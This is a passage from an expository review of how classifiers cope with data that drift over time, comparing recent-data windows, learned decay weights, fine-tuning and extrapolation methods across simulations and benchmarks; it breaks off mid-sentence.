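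Even the discrepancy can count changes that do no harm. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) gives two examples from linear regression. In the first, only the measurement noise grows over time. This raises every predictor's loss by the same amount, so the best predictor stays the same and the entire history remains useful. A bound based on the discrepancy would still favour discarding old data. In the second, the distribution of the inputs changes (covariate shift), but the true relationship is assumed to be linear, so old examples still help to estimate the same line. If the relationship were curved, the best-fitting straight line would change with the inputs.

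They also show that small drift does less damage than the discrepancy suggests. Under squared loss, the error added by a slightly displaced predictor grows with the square of the displacement, as it does for the mean, whereas the discrepancy grows linearly. Ignoring constants, for a model with one parameter and steady drift of 0.001 per observation, their formulas give a best horizon of about 100 observations if drift enters squared and about 32 if it does not. A developer who relied on the cruder linear bound would discard about two thirds of the useful history. The result is for regression and does not automatically apply to a classifier's error rate.

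### Choosing a window without knowing the drift rate

All the formulas so far require Δ, which developers rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal's method does without it. It starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window as long as the data give no sign of harm:

1. Take the last r examples and the last 2r examples.
2. Find the largest difference in average loss between the two sets over all classifiers in the class.
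3. If the difference is no more than four times a bound on the sampling noise at r, double r and repeat. Otherwise, stop and train on the last r examples.

The method checks whether the older half of the larger window looks different enough from the newer half to outweigh the benefit of more data. It does this without estimating the drift. If nothing has changed, it keeps doubling the window until it runs out of history, and does almost as well as a method that correctly assumes the data are stable.

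Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off between noise and drift, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their method can also beat a window computed from a known Δ. In one of their examples, the labels of two tiny groups of inputs flip back and forth, so the data change by Δ at every step but are never further than Δ from the present. The standard formula gives a window of about Δ^(−2/3) examples, but the whole history is useful, and the adaptive method uses all of it.

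A constant factor can still be large. Consider the drifting mean at Δ = 0.01, with a simplified test that compares averages and stops when they differ by more than four standard errors. The averages of the last 16 and last 32 periods differ by about 0.08, below the threshold of 0.10. Those of the last 32 and last 64 differ by 0.16, above the threshold of 0.07, so the test typically selects 32 periods. The squared error is 0.0275, over nine times that of the best window and worse than using the latest period alone. The high threshold protects against false alarms, but it also lets slow drift accumulate for a long time before the test detects it.

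The method also assumes that the examples are independent and that a computer can find the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors. Step 2 amounts to training on the last 2r examples with the labels of the newer half flipped, which is hard to do exactly for many classes. An approximation works but weakens the guarantee. The bound on the noise is also a weakness because it must hold for the worst possible distribution. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) instead estimates the noise from the data, for the simpler problem of learning how often each of a set of values occurs.

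Later methods compare each window with all the shorter ones. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) follows a principle Huang and Wang proposed in 2025, to prefer the statistically more stable solution, usually the one with more data, unless it is significantly worse. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) applies an adaptive window to test data, where the same trade-off arises because last week's labelled examples may be too few to rank two models, while last year's may rank them wrongly. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) uses each window to estimate the difference between two models, then measures how far that estimate is from the estimate for each shorter window. It subtracts what noise could explain and treats the largest remainder as the error from stale data. It then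 picks the window with the smallest sum of this error and the noise.

### Sudden breaks, seasons and rare classes

The cube-root rule assumes that data become steadily less relevant with age, but a sudden break makes all earlier data less relevant at once. Suppose the mean jumped by D four periods ago and has been stable since. A window of up to four periods has no bias, and a longer window of w periods has a squared bias of D²(1 − 4/w)². In the example with 100 measurements per period, the best window after a jump of 0.5 is four periods, with an error of 0.0025. Adding one older period raises the error to 0.012. After a jump of 0.05, the best window is eight periods, with an error of 0.0019. Data from before a small break can therefore be worth keeping, as Brock and Nagler also find for regression models.

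A short enough window handles a large break better than exponential weights do. Four periods after the break, a three-period window contains no old data, whereas weights with γ = 0.5, which have the same effective sample size, still place a sixteenth of the total weight on old data. However, it is hard to know when the break occurred. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of methods that detect change from a classifier's errors, notes that large windows may miss rapid drift and small ones may not capture gradual change.

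When data are seasonal, older data can be more relevant than newer data. Suppose the mean is 0.5 in winter and −0.5 in summer, each season lasts one period, and the next period is a winter. Using the latest period alone gives an error of 1.01, and using the last two together gives 0.255. Using the last four winters, without the summers between them, gives 0.0025. No window of recent data can select only the winters, and neither can weights that only decline with age, because the last summer is more recent than the last winter. The solution is to make the season an input to the model, or to choose old data by their similarity to the expected conditions.

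Rare classes need longer histories than common ones. If a class makes up 0.5% of examples and each period has 100, a six-period window contains three examples of it on average, and has a 5% chance of containing none. The best window for estimating the mean of this class alone is 34 periods instead of six, if the mean drifts by 0.01 per period like the rest. A single window for all classes will therefore be too long for the common ones or too short for the rare ones. Keeping examples of rare classes for longer avoids this but makes those classes look more common than they are, so the developer has to correct for it using the current class frequencies.

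### Why windows do not look ahead

Using a recent window or giving older data less weight can bring a model closer to the present, but not past the latest data. In the example of the drifting mean, even a window of one period is a full step behind its target. Unlimited measurements in every period would remove the noise but leave an error of Δ². At Δ = 0.1, this lag accounts for half of the smallest achievable error, 0.02. Removing it would require modelling the change itself, for example by fitting a trend.

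The guarantees for classifiers have the same limitation. Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee applies to the distribution of the latest example, not the next one. Bounds that cover the next example, such as Mohri and Muñoz Medina's, have to assume that the distribution changes little between the two. In the seasonal example, a method that correctly identifies the summer data as current will make confident but wrong predictions about the coming winter.

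The lag grows the longer a model is used without an update. For a prediction h periods ahead, the average lag is h + (w − 1)/2 steps. At Δ = 0.01 and five periods ahead, the best window falls from six periods to four, but using the shorter window only reduces the error from 0.0073 to 0.0067. Of the remaining error, 0.0025 comes from the five steps between the latest data and the target, and no choice of window can remove it.

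## Does training on recent data help in practice?

Favouring recent data has raised accuracy on some tasks, made no difference on others and lowered it by almost ten points on a few. The experiments differ as well as the tasks. A shorter window usually also means fewer examples, so when a classifier trained on the last four years does worse than one trained on the last twenty, the reason could be either the age of its examples or their number. The experiments also differ in how long they train the classifier and whether they keep the old data.

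### Separating age from amount

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, use a simple design to separate the two. They imagine a hospital that trains a classifier at some date in the past, using only the records available by then, and they test it on every later period. For each date they train three versions:

- one on the last four periods,
- one on the full history,
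- one on a random sample of the full history that is as large as the four-period window.

The window and the sample contain the same number of records, so any difference between them comes from the records' age. The sample covers the same years as the full history, so any difference between those two comes from the number of records.

The drifting mean shows why all three are needed. Suppose there are 20 past periods with 100 measurements each, and the reduced sample contains 20 measurements from each. The expected squared errors are as follows.

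| Data used | Δ = 0.002 | Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 periods (400 measurements) | 0.0025 | 0.0031 |
| All 20 periods, reduced to 400 measurements | 0.0029 | 0.0135 |
| All 20 periods (2,000 measurements) | 0.0009 | 0.0115 |

When training sets are the same size, recent data work better at both rates of drift. Under slow drift, however, the full history works better still, because the 1,600 extra measurements reduce noise more than their age increases bias. Old examples can therefore be worth keeping even when recent ones are more useful.

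Zhou and colleagues applied their design to six sources of medical data, including a cancer registry that covers 1975 to 2013, two sets of Covid-19 records and a collection of chest X-rays. They used logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. Training on the full history worked best in many cases, while training on the recent window worked better in others, depending on the dataset.

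They chose a window of four periods because a shorter window might contain too few patients with the outcome of interest. Their smallest dataset has 35,293 Covid-19 patients from southwestern Pennsylvania, of whom 1,516 died within 90 days of their test. That is about 63 deaths a month over two years, so a classifier trained on only the latest month would have few deaths to learn from.

Old data can remain useful after a sudden break. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Nestor and others, of an intensive-care unit that changed its record system in 2008. Mortality predictions suddenly got worse, but Nestor's team largely overcame the drop by training on the full history and grouping the raw entries into clinical concepts. Part of the change was evidently in how the hospital recorded its patients, and better features could correct for that without discarding any patients' records.

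### Adding older years one at a time

*When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025; not the Wild-Time team) keeps the model and test set fixed and extends the training window further back step by step. Each extension therefore adds more data as well as older data, as it would for a developer deciding how far back to go.

They begin with a simulation of 50 periods, each with 5,000 artificial examples that have 19 features and a yes-or-no label. A logistic regression predicts the labels of the last period. Its training data consist at first of the period just before, and then extend further and further back. The researchers ran four versions:

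- **No shift.** The AUC rises slightly at first and then stays level.
- **Covariate shift only.** The AUC stays level throughout.
- **Concept drift only.** The AUC holds for a while, then falls steadily as the window grows.
- **Both kinds of shift.** The AUC also falls, but less than under concept drift alone.

The decline under concept drift follows from the simulation's design, in which the coefficients linking the features to the label move in a straight line from their starting values to their final ones. A model trained only on the latest period is behind its target by one forty-ninth of that distance, while a model trained on all 49 earlier periods learns roughly the average of their coefficients, which is about halfway back to the start.

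To measure the effect, the researchers gave each training window a concept-drift score. For every test example, they compared the label probabilities under the training coefficients with those under the test coefficients, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum. They fitted a linear regression of AUC on this score. The coefficient was −0.404 under concept drift alone, so an increase of 0.01 in the score went with a loss of about 0.004 in AUC. When covariate shift was also present, the coefficient was −0.665. The coefficients for covariate shift were −0.0001 when it occurred alone and −0.0205 when it was combined with concept drift, and neither differed significantly from zero.

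Two of these results depend a good deal on the set-up. A logistic regression with 19 features has 20 parameters, and 5,000 examples are almost enough to estimate them, so more data soon stopped helping. With more features or fewer examples per period, the gains would last longer and any decline would begin later. Covariate shift was harmless partly because the classifier has the same form as the process that generated the labels, which is also true in Brock and Nagler's regression example.

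### Twenty-three colleges, three patterns

The same study also used real data on 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. The task was to predict whether a first-year student would enrol again the following autumn. For each college, the researchers tested on the students who entered in 2021. The training windows all ended in 2020 and started as early as 2010.

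As the window grew, the AUC hardly changed at some colleges, rose steadily but modestly at others, and at the rest rose at first and then fell as the oldest years were included. Each college admitted about 4,700 students a year on average, close to the 5,000 examples per period in the simulation, so one would expect only small gains from more data.

Across all colleges and windows, neither kind of shift had a significant effect on AUC. The researchers then divided the training sets into three groups by size. The coefficient for concept drift became more negative as size increased, reaching −0.541 (p = 0.003) in the largest group. Sampling noise can hide the damage from old data when there are few examples. The result agrees with the theory of the optimal window, in which more data per period favour a shorter window.

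The estimates are less reliable than those from the simulation. The true coefficients for real students are unknown, so the researchers estimated each student's chance of returning from the outcomes of the most similar students, once in the training data and once in the test data. This comparison is also affected by changes in the student body, so they used a random forest to predict the score from covariate shift and kept only the residual. A longer window at the same college includes more students as well as students from earlier years, so it is hard to tell whether a change in AUC comes from the amount of data or its age. The only test year fell in the Covid-19 pandemic, and data from 2015 might have been more useful for predicting an ordinary year.

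In the larger training sets, the interaction between the two kinds of shift was positive. The regression predicts AUC, where higher is better, so a positive interaction would normally mean that concept drift does less harm when the inputs have changed too. The simulated AUC curves also suggest this. Yao, Tang and colleagues instead conclude that the two shifts compound each other's damage, which doesn't seem to follow from their regression.

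### When one group changes faster than another

A longer training window can also widen the performance gap between groups of people. In another simulation, a single model served two groups, and the link between features and label changed for only one of them. As the window grew, the AUC fell for the changing group and gradually rose for the stable one. Old data remain accurate for the stable group, so adding them pulls the model's coefficients towards that group.

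The measure of unfairness is the AUC gap, the largest difference in AUC between any two groups. In the simulation, the gap was about 0.025 wider for every 0.01 difference between the groups' concept drift scores (a coefficient of 2.51). When only the inputs of one group changed, the gap stayed flat.

With two characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity, the effects did not simply add up. The gap for people in both groups could shrink if the drift associated with both characteristics went in the same direction, and could grow if the directions were opposite.

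For the colleges, the researchers compared four groups defined by sex and by whether a student belongs to an underrepresented minority. A larger difference in concept drift again went with a larger AUC gap, with a coefficient of 0.556 (p = 0.002), about a fifth of the one in the simulation. Differences in covariate shift had no detectable effect (0.0055, p = 0.916). No group did consistently worse across the colleges, so the results don't support a general rule about which groups old data disadvantage, but they are a reason to check each group separately when choosing a window. Men from underrepresented minorities made up only 12.9% of the students, so a substantial loss for them might barely lower the overall AUC.

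If the chance of returning fell equally for all students, their ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but every predicted probability would be too high. A college that acts on the probabilities themselves could therefore have more reason to prefer recent data than these results suggest.

### Updating year by year

Wild-Time compares sequential fine-tuning with ordinary training (ERM), using the same training years for both. Fine-tuning goes through the years in order, ending with the most recent. The scores are averages over the later test years.

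| Task | ERM | Sequential fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles | 45.94 | 50.31 | +4.37 |
| Yearbook portraits | 79.50 | 81.98 | +2.48 |
| Hospital readmission | 61.33 | 62.19 | +0.86 |
| HuffPost headlines | 70.42 | 69.59 | −0.83 |
| Hospital mortality (AUC) | 72.89 | 63.37 | −9.52 |
| Satellite images | 54.07 | 44.25 | −9.82 |

Only the differences on paper titles and satellite images are clearly larger than the variation between training runs. For ERM, the standard deviation was 3.5 points on readmission and even larger on mortality. The advantage on portraits is also doubtful, because Yao and colleagues list the same average and worst-year scores, 81.98 and 69.62, for ERM in an appendix. One of the two tables is probably wrong.

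The two clear results held when the researchers changed the network. Fine-tuning was 7 to 10 points worse on satellite images with each of three networks, and 3.5 to 4.5 points better on paper titles with each of three language models.

For satellite images, ERM was already training mostly on recent data, since 74% of the 76,863 training images come from 2010 to 2012, the last three of the eleven training years. Fine-tuning on recent images therefore had little to add, and it could still make the model forget what it had learned from earlier ones. The number of images also mattered, because a model that has to recognise 62 kinds of land use needs many examples. When the researchers cut the training share from 90% of each year's images to 30%, ERM's accuracy fell from 54.07% to 50.63%. The satellite results therefore don't show that recent data are harmful.

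On paper titles, the same cut made almost no difference to ERM (46.07% instead of 45.94%), but this does not prove that extra titles don't help. ERM was trained for 6,000 updates of 64 titles each, so it used at most 384,000 titles, or 38% of the roughly one million in the full training set. When computing time is the limit, each old title takes the place of a newer one, and the choice of period matters more than the size of the archive. With enough updates to use every title, ERM might have come closer to fine-tuning.

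Sequential fine-tuning is thus an imperfect test of recency, because it simultaneously changes the order of the data, the effective weight of each year and how much the model forgets. Some failures may have little to do with time. With 30% of the data, the fine-tuned portrait classifier was right on only 52% of later portraits and 46% of held-out portraits from its own training years. Guessing would have done about as well, which suggests that the training itself failed.

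### Learning how quickly each photograph ages

A cleaner test is to keep all the old data throughout training and change only its weight. Jain and Shenoy, of Google Research, did this with 39 million Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014, training a classifier to assign each photograph to one of 712 regions of the world.

Before testing their own method, Jain and Shenoy compared two ways to train a model on the same photographs, as summarised in *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift* (2024). One shuffled the photographs and went through the whole set several times. The other went through each month's photographs several times before moving on to the next month. They report that the shuffled model was far more accurate over the training period, because the other had forgotten much of the early data. They then froze both models and tested them on later photographs. Both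 got worse, but the model trained month by month declined much more slowly, since it depended less on old data.

A model whose accuracy declines more slowly can still be less accurate. An ordinary model trained on shuffled data scored 45.9% in the first test year and 41.0% in the fifth. A model trained month by month that never declined would overtake it within five years only if it started less than 4.9 points behind. Jain and Shenoy aimed to combine the accuracy of shuffled training with the slower decline of month-by-month training.

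Their method, MUSCATEL, learns a separate rate of ageing for each photograph. It works as follows:

1. Divide the photographs by date. About 18 million from the first 54 months train the classifier, 2 million from the next six months help to set the weights, and 19 million from the following five years are for testing.
2. Show each training photograph to a small second network, the scorer. Its output is a set of 16 numbers, one for each of 16 fixed rates of decay, and each rate is twice the one before.
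3. Combine these numbers with the photograph's age to get its weight, and train the classifier on the weighted loss.
4. Measure the classifier's loss on the 2 million newer photographs, and adjust the scorer to reduce it. A training photograph gains weight if learning from it moves the classifier in a direction that also lowers the loss on the newer ones.
5. Repeat the last three steps until the classifier stops improving.

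If g_k(x) is the scorer's output for photograph x and decay rate b_k, the weight is

$$v(x,t)=\sum_{k=1}^{16} g_k(x)\,e^{-b_k(T-t)}$$

Suppose there were only two decay rates, with half-lives of one year and eight years. A four-year-old photograph would have a weight of 0.06 if it depended entirely on the fast rate, 0.71 if it depended entirely on the slow rate, and 0.38 if it depended equally on both. The weight might be close to 0.06 for a picture of a mobile phone and close to 0.71 for a picture of a mountain.

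The following figures show accuracy, in per cent, in each of the five test years. The original table labels them error rates, but the text treats them as accuracies. RHO-loss, the best of the rival methods, uses held-out data to select training examples.

| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.9 | 45.4 | 44.1 | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| RHO-loss | 47.2 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 43.3 |
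| Learned decay | 49.1 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 47.2 |

The learned decay's advantage over ERM grew from 3.2 points in the first year to 6.2 in the fifth, a relative gain of 15%. Over that period, ERM lost 4.9 points and the learned decay lost only 1.9. But the method was somewhat less accurate on the distant past, and each pass through the data took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as with ERM.

Some of this gain comes from guiding the scorer with six months of photographs newer than the training set, rather than from favouring recent data. ERM does not use those photographs in this way. RHO-loss has a comparable target, so it is a fairer comparison, and the advantage over it was 1.9 to 3.9 points. A developer could also add these 2 million newer photographs to the training set, though this would enlarge it by only a ninth.

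Jain and Shenoy also compared their method with simpler versions of it. Equal weights did worst, followed by a single decay rate for all photographs, then a mixture of rates shared by all photographs. A separate mixture for each photograph did best. The improvement from equal weights to a single rate is the most direct evidence that recency helps, because only the weights differ. On average, the learned weights fell more slowly with age than the best single exponential curve, but photographs of the same age had very different weights. On CLEAR, the set of Flickr photographs that Lin and colleagues collected, the scorer gave the highest weights to photographs of modern-looking cameras and computers. It could therefore give an old photograph a high weight if it resembled newer ones.

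The method also did better than ERM on the five Wild-Time tasks that Jain and Shenoy tried. On satellite images it scored 56.95%, almost 3 points above ERM, whereas sequential fine-tuning had scored almost 10 points below ERM. The loss from fine-tuning therefore came from how it favours recent data, not from the fact that it does so. On paper titles the learned decay scored 49.57%, well above ERM but slightly below fine-tuning.

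However, learned decay also improved accuracy on held-out data from the training years, by 1.8 points on satellite images and 2.1 on paper titles. Putting less weight on the past should, if anything, have lowered these scores. Jain and Shenoy suggest that the method learned features that stay valid over time. But they took the ERM scores from the published benchmark, so differences in how the two teams trained their models could also explain part of the gain.

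### Old examples as a starting point

Developers often have a little labelled data from the present and much more from the past. In *Seq-to-Final*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) test how to train a classifier in this situation. They build sequences of four periods from standard sets of small photographs and change the data from one period to the next, for example by rotating the images or swapping the labels. Of the 20,000 labelled examples, 4,000 come from the final period, and the aim is to classify new images from that period.

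The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 12 network designs. The last column shows how well a model does with 20,000 examples from the final period, data that the developer doesn't have.

| Changes, in order | Final period only | All periods together | Earlier periods, then fine-tuning | 20,000 final examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, swapped labels, rotation | 54 | 51 | 58 | 66 |
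| Rotation, noise, swapped labels | 54 | 19 | 61 | 66 |
| Rotation that depends on the class | 59 | 57 | 63 | 72 |
| Redder images | 55 | 65 | 67 | 68 |
| New subtypes within each class | 40 | 48 | 51 | 55 |
| Yearbook portraits by decade | 82 | 86 | 89 | – |

In every row, training on the earlier periods and then fine-tuning on the final one worked better than training on the final period alone or on all periods mixed together. When the only change was that the images became redder, old examples were almost as useful as new ones, and discarding them would have lowered performance by 12 points.

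The second row is an extreme case of concept drift. The labels change just before the final period, so 16,000 of the 20,000 training examples have the wrong label. Training on all 20,000 gave an accuracy of 19%, far below the 54% from training on the final period alone. The outdated examples did help when they were used first. A network trained on those 16,000 and then on the 4,000 current examples reached 61%, because it had learned to recognise shapes and textures from the old images and only had to relearn how these features corresponded to the labels. Ji and colleagues got 64% by adjusting the last layer first and then the whole network.

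Using the order of the earlier periods made little difference. In each of the five artificial sequences, fine-tuning on each period in turn came within two points of training on all the earlier periods together. For portraits, fine-tuning in turn scored 94% and training on them together scored 89%, but adjusting the last layer first scored 93% without using the order. Ji and colleagues conclude that methods that use the order offer no clear benefit over those that ignore it.

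This experiment favours methods that adapt to the present, because its test images come from the same period as the newest training data. A method that fits that period very closely does not score lower for doing so. Jain and Shenoy's five-year test is closer to the situation of a developer who deploys a model and does not update it.

### When recency helped, did nothing or hurt

The effect of favouring recent data depended on what was changing, how many recent examples there were, and how the old ones were handled.

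| Situation | Effect of favouring recent data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept drift, with many examples per period | Helped | The simulation; some colleges |
| A limited number of training updates | Helped | Paper titles in Wild-Time |
| Only the inputs change, and the model suits old and new inputs alike | Little or no effect | The simulation |
| Few recent examples, and old labels still correct | Hurt, if it meant discarding old data | Redder images in Seq-to-Final |
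| Training data already mostly recent, and the update causes forgetting | Hurt | Satellite images in Wild-Time |

Methods that reduced the influence of old data without discarding it had the best record. Learned decay outperformed ERM on every task for which Jain and Shenoy compared the two, and training on past data then fine-tuning on present data performed best in all six of Ji and colleagues' sequences. Short windows and sequential updates had mixed results. Developers who can keep their old data therefore have good reason to start from a model trained on all of it, and to test on later data whether giving recent data more weight improves the model. However, the results for learned decay come from its inventors, and a single decay rate is simpler and easier to check.

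## Can a model be extrapolated beyond its latest data?

Extrapolation tries to remove the lag that even the best window leaves, by estimating how the data are changing and carrying the change forward.

In the drifting-mean example, with 100 measurements per period and σ² = 1, a developer could fit a straight line through the averages of the last 20 periods and extend it to predict the next period. If the drift is linear, the line has no lag, and its expected squared error is 0.0022 at any speed of drift. Under slow drift (Δ = 0.01), this is only slightly lower than the best window's error of 0.0029. Under fast drift (Δ = 0.1), the best window is the latest period alone, and its error is about nine times the line's.

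That advantage depends on what the mean does next. The errors for Δ = 0.1 are as follows.

| Next period | Line through 20 periods | Latest period alone |
|---|---|---|
| The drift continues | 0.0022 | 0.020 |
| The drift stops | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| The drift reverses | 0.042 | 0.020 |

Whether to extrapolate therefore depends on how likely the drift is to continue. If the drift will either continue or stop, the line has the lower expected error when the chance of continuing is above about 11%. If it will either continue or reverse, that chance has to be above about 55%.

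The length of the history matters too. Even if the drift continues, a line through four periods has an error of 0.015, but a line through two periods has an error of 0.05, which is worse than not extrapolating. Many datasets have only a few periods; the headlines in Wild-Time, for example, have four training years.

### Giving the classifier the date

Temporal domain generalisation is the task of predicting a classifier for an unseen future period, with each period treated as a "domain". The simplest approach is to make the date one of the classifier's inputs. This can fail badly on its own, because the training data contain only a few dates and a flexible network can learn a separate rule for each.

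*Training for the Future* (Nasery, Thakur and colleagues, 2021) shows this using artificial data with yes-or-no features and labels. The first feature agrees with the label 60% of the time in the first period, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. A second feature agrees 60% of the time in every period. Each of three others agrees 99% of the time in a single period and is random in the rest. A network with the date as an input reached 99% accuracy on the training periods by switching from one short-lived feature to the next. In the fourth period its accuracy was 49.5%, no better than guessing.

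Their remedy, gradient interpolation, penalises such switching:

1. Train the network, with the date as an input, on all the training periods.
2. Take an example from time t in one of the last two periods, and choose a nearby time t − δ.
3. Compute the network's output for this example at t − δ, and how fast the output is changing there. Extend that straight line to t.
4. Add the loss of the extended value to the ordinary loss, and adjust the network to reduce the sum.

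If F(x, t) is the network's output for input x at time t, the loss is

$$\ell\big(y,F(x,t)\big)+\lambda\max_{|\delta|<r}\ \ell\Big(y,\;F(x,t-\delta)+\delta\,\frac{\partial F(x,t-\delta)}{\partial t}\Big)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and r the range of nearby times. Within that range, the algorithm searches for the δ that gives the largest loss. A network that suddenly switches features has slopes that lead to wrong predictions, so it pays a high penalty. A negative δ puts the starting point after t, possibly after the last training period, and the loss then also shapes the network's output for dates without data.

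On the artificial data, gradient interpolation raised accuracy in the fourth period to 70.9%. The first feature alone would have done much better, since by then it agrees with the label 90% of the time.

### Predicting the next network

A more ambitious approach treats the classifier's weights as a series to forecast. Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022), in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, do this with a method called DRAIN, in which one network writes the weights of another:

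1. An LSTM, a network for sequences that carries a memory from step to step, produces a short vector for the first period.
2. A decoder turns the vector into a full set of weights for the classifier.
3. The classifier's loss on data from that period trains the LSTM and the decoder.
4. An encoder compresses the weights into the input for the next step, and the process repeats for each period.
5. After the last training period, the LSTM runs one more step, and the decoder produces weights for a period without data.

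To limit forgetting, DRAIN also adds a fraction of the weights from the preceding few periods to each new set.

The table shows both methods' error rates on the test period, in per cent, next to three simple policies.

| Dataset | All periods together | Latest period only | Sequential fine-tuning | Gradient interpolation | DRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rotating crescents of points | 22.4 | 14.9 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
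| Rotating handwritten digits | 18.6 | 17.2 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Electricity demand | 23.0 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| Popularity of online news | 33.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 34.9 | 38.3 |

The first two datasets are ideal for extrapolation because the researchers built the trend into them. The crescents turn by 18 degrees per period and the digits by 15, and both continue at the same rate in the test period, so the assumption that the trend will continue is certain to hold. The electricity data are real, and the gain on them is large. DRAIN did worse than every simple policy on the online news data, where there is little drift.

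Most of the gain on the crescents came from making the network depend on the date. Nasery and colleagues' time-dependent network had an error of 4.1% even when trained without the extra loss. The extra loss mattered more on the digits, where it reduced the error from 10.3% to 7.7%.

These are small problems. The crescents have ten periods of 200 points each, and the digits have five periods of 1,000 images each. DRAIN's classifier for the crescents has two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 2,750 weights. Each dataset also has only one test period, so each score measures extrapolation to a single future period.

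DRAIN is hard to scale up because the decoder's last layer needs a connection from each of its inputs to every weight it produces. If that layer has 100 inputs, a decoder for a model of 70 million weights would itself have 7 billion weights. *Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization* (2023) compared three versions of DRAIN, which used between 8 million and 254 million parameters, with a method that learns prompts, extra inputs that steer a model. The prompt method used 94,000 parameters and had about the same error as the largest version of DRAIN.

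Both methods predict the next period in a regular sequence. *FreKoo++* (2026) defines the continuous version of the task as producing weights for any future date from data collected at irregular times. Koodos, the system in *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2024), compresses the classifier's weights and models their movement with a Koopman operator. This approach looks for a description of a system in which complicated movement becomes linear. For example, when a number is squared at every step, its logarithm doubles, which is a linear change. If the compressed weights move in such a regular way, Koodos can compute their values at any later date and convert them back into a classifier. *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (2026) continues in this direction, but the public datasets with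 continuous dates remain small.

### Time vectors

Language models are far too large for a decoder of this kind, but developers can do simple arithmetic on their weights. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (Nylund, Gururangan and Smith, 2023) fine-tunes a pretrained model on text from a single month or year, then subtracts the original weights to get a time vector. Adding this vector to the pretrained model improves performance on text from that period.

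Vectors for neighbouring periods lie closer together than vectors for distant ones, so a mixture of the vectors for 2012 and 2016 can serve as a model for 2014 without training on text from that year. Nylund and colleagues report that such mixtures work better on periods in between and on future periods, for several tasks and model sizes.

To update a classifier to a later year, the method also needs text from that year. Suppose a developer has a headline classifier from 2015 and unlabelled articles from 2017. In its simplest form, the update is

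$$\text{classifier}_{2017}\approx\text{classifier}_{2015}+\big(\text{language model}_{2017}-\text{language model}_{2015}\big)$$

This method assumes that the task-specific part of the weights stays the same while the language changes. It needs no new labels, but it only adapts the model to present data and does not forecast future changes. It also cannot detect concept drift that does not appear in the text, because unlabelled articles do not show which section an editor would now put them in.

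### A test without future data

In *Temporal Generalization: A Reality Check*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) ask whether simple arithmetic on a model's weights can improve its future performance when no future data are available. They object that earlier studies used small problems, did not explain clearly how they chose their settings or, in the case of time vectors, used labelled future data to choose them.

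In their own test, a developer updates a model by sequential fine-tuning and saves its weights after each period as a checkpoint. A method may then use only the saved checkpoints θ_1, …, θ_t to produce weights for later periods. They compared the latest checkpoint θ_t with three alternatives:

- **Averaging** combines the checkpoints as Σ α_i θ_i, where the α_i are not negative and sum to one.
- **Downscaling** multiplies all the latest weights by a number α between 0 and 1, giving αθ_t.
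- **Taylor extrapolation** extends the line through two checkpoints, giving θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_{t−1}) if they are one period apart. With α = 1, it repeats the last change in full.

A developer can choose α without future data by treating the latest period, t, as the future. Using only the checkpoints up to t − 1, the developer tries different values of α and keeps the one that works best on held-out data from period t. The developer then applies that value to the checkpoints up to t.

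The researchers ran the test on T5 language models with 70 million and 770 million parameters. They trained the models month by month on news from 2012 to 2016, both to predict text and to write summaries, and tested them on the following 12 months. They also trained smaller networks on the portraits, headlines, paper titles and satellite images from Wild-Time, and tested each network on the next three to ten years.

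Updating clearly mattered, since a summarisation model trained only once, in January 2012, had about 30% higher perplexity on later months than one updated monthly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between. But none of the alternatives consistently beat the latest checkpoint. The table gives the average accuracy on future years, in per cent.

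| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint | 92.64 | 70.59 | 47.34 | 32.27 |
| Downscaling | 92.62 | 70.60 | 47.34 | 32.27 |
| Average of checkpoints | 87.34 | 68.84 | 41.10 | 28.57 |
| Taylor extrapolation | 81.83 | 66.27 | 40.72 | 12.51 |
| Cumulative training | 92.10 | 69.37 | 42.81 | 32.76 |

Cumulative training was slightly ahead on satellite images, by about as much as results varied between runs. On portraits, a method that protects weights important for earlier data led with a score of 92.82, but the lead was again negligible.

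Some entries in the published table are doubtful. Two of the other methods have exactly the same scores as each other on both portraits and paper titles. On satellite images, Taylor extrapolation has a higher score for the worst year (14.70) than for the average year, which is impossible. The general pattern doesn't depend on these figures, since extrapolation also lost 4 to 11 points on the other three datasets.

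Losses that large are surprising, because a step of α = 0 gives the latest checkpoint, and a well-tuned extrapolation should rarely do much worse than that. Either the step that suited the last period worked poorly on later ones, or there was a problem with the tuning.

### Why the best step was often below one

To find out why extrapolation failed, Madaan and colleagues used future data, which their own rule excluded, to choose α for the summarisation task. The best value varied from month to month and was often below one and sometimes negative. The candidate values in their experiments lay between −1 and 1. If this search used the same range, it could not have found a value above one, so the negative values are the stronger evidence.

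A negative step seems to mean that the trend had reversed, but noise can produce one even when the trend continues. Suppose a developer knows only the averages of the last two periods of the drifting mean, each with a noise variance of v = 0.01. Extrapolating by a step α has an expected squared error of

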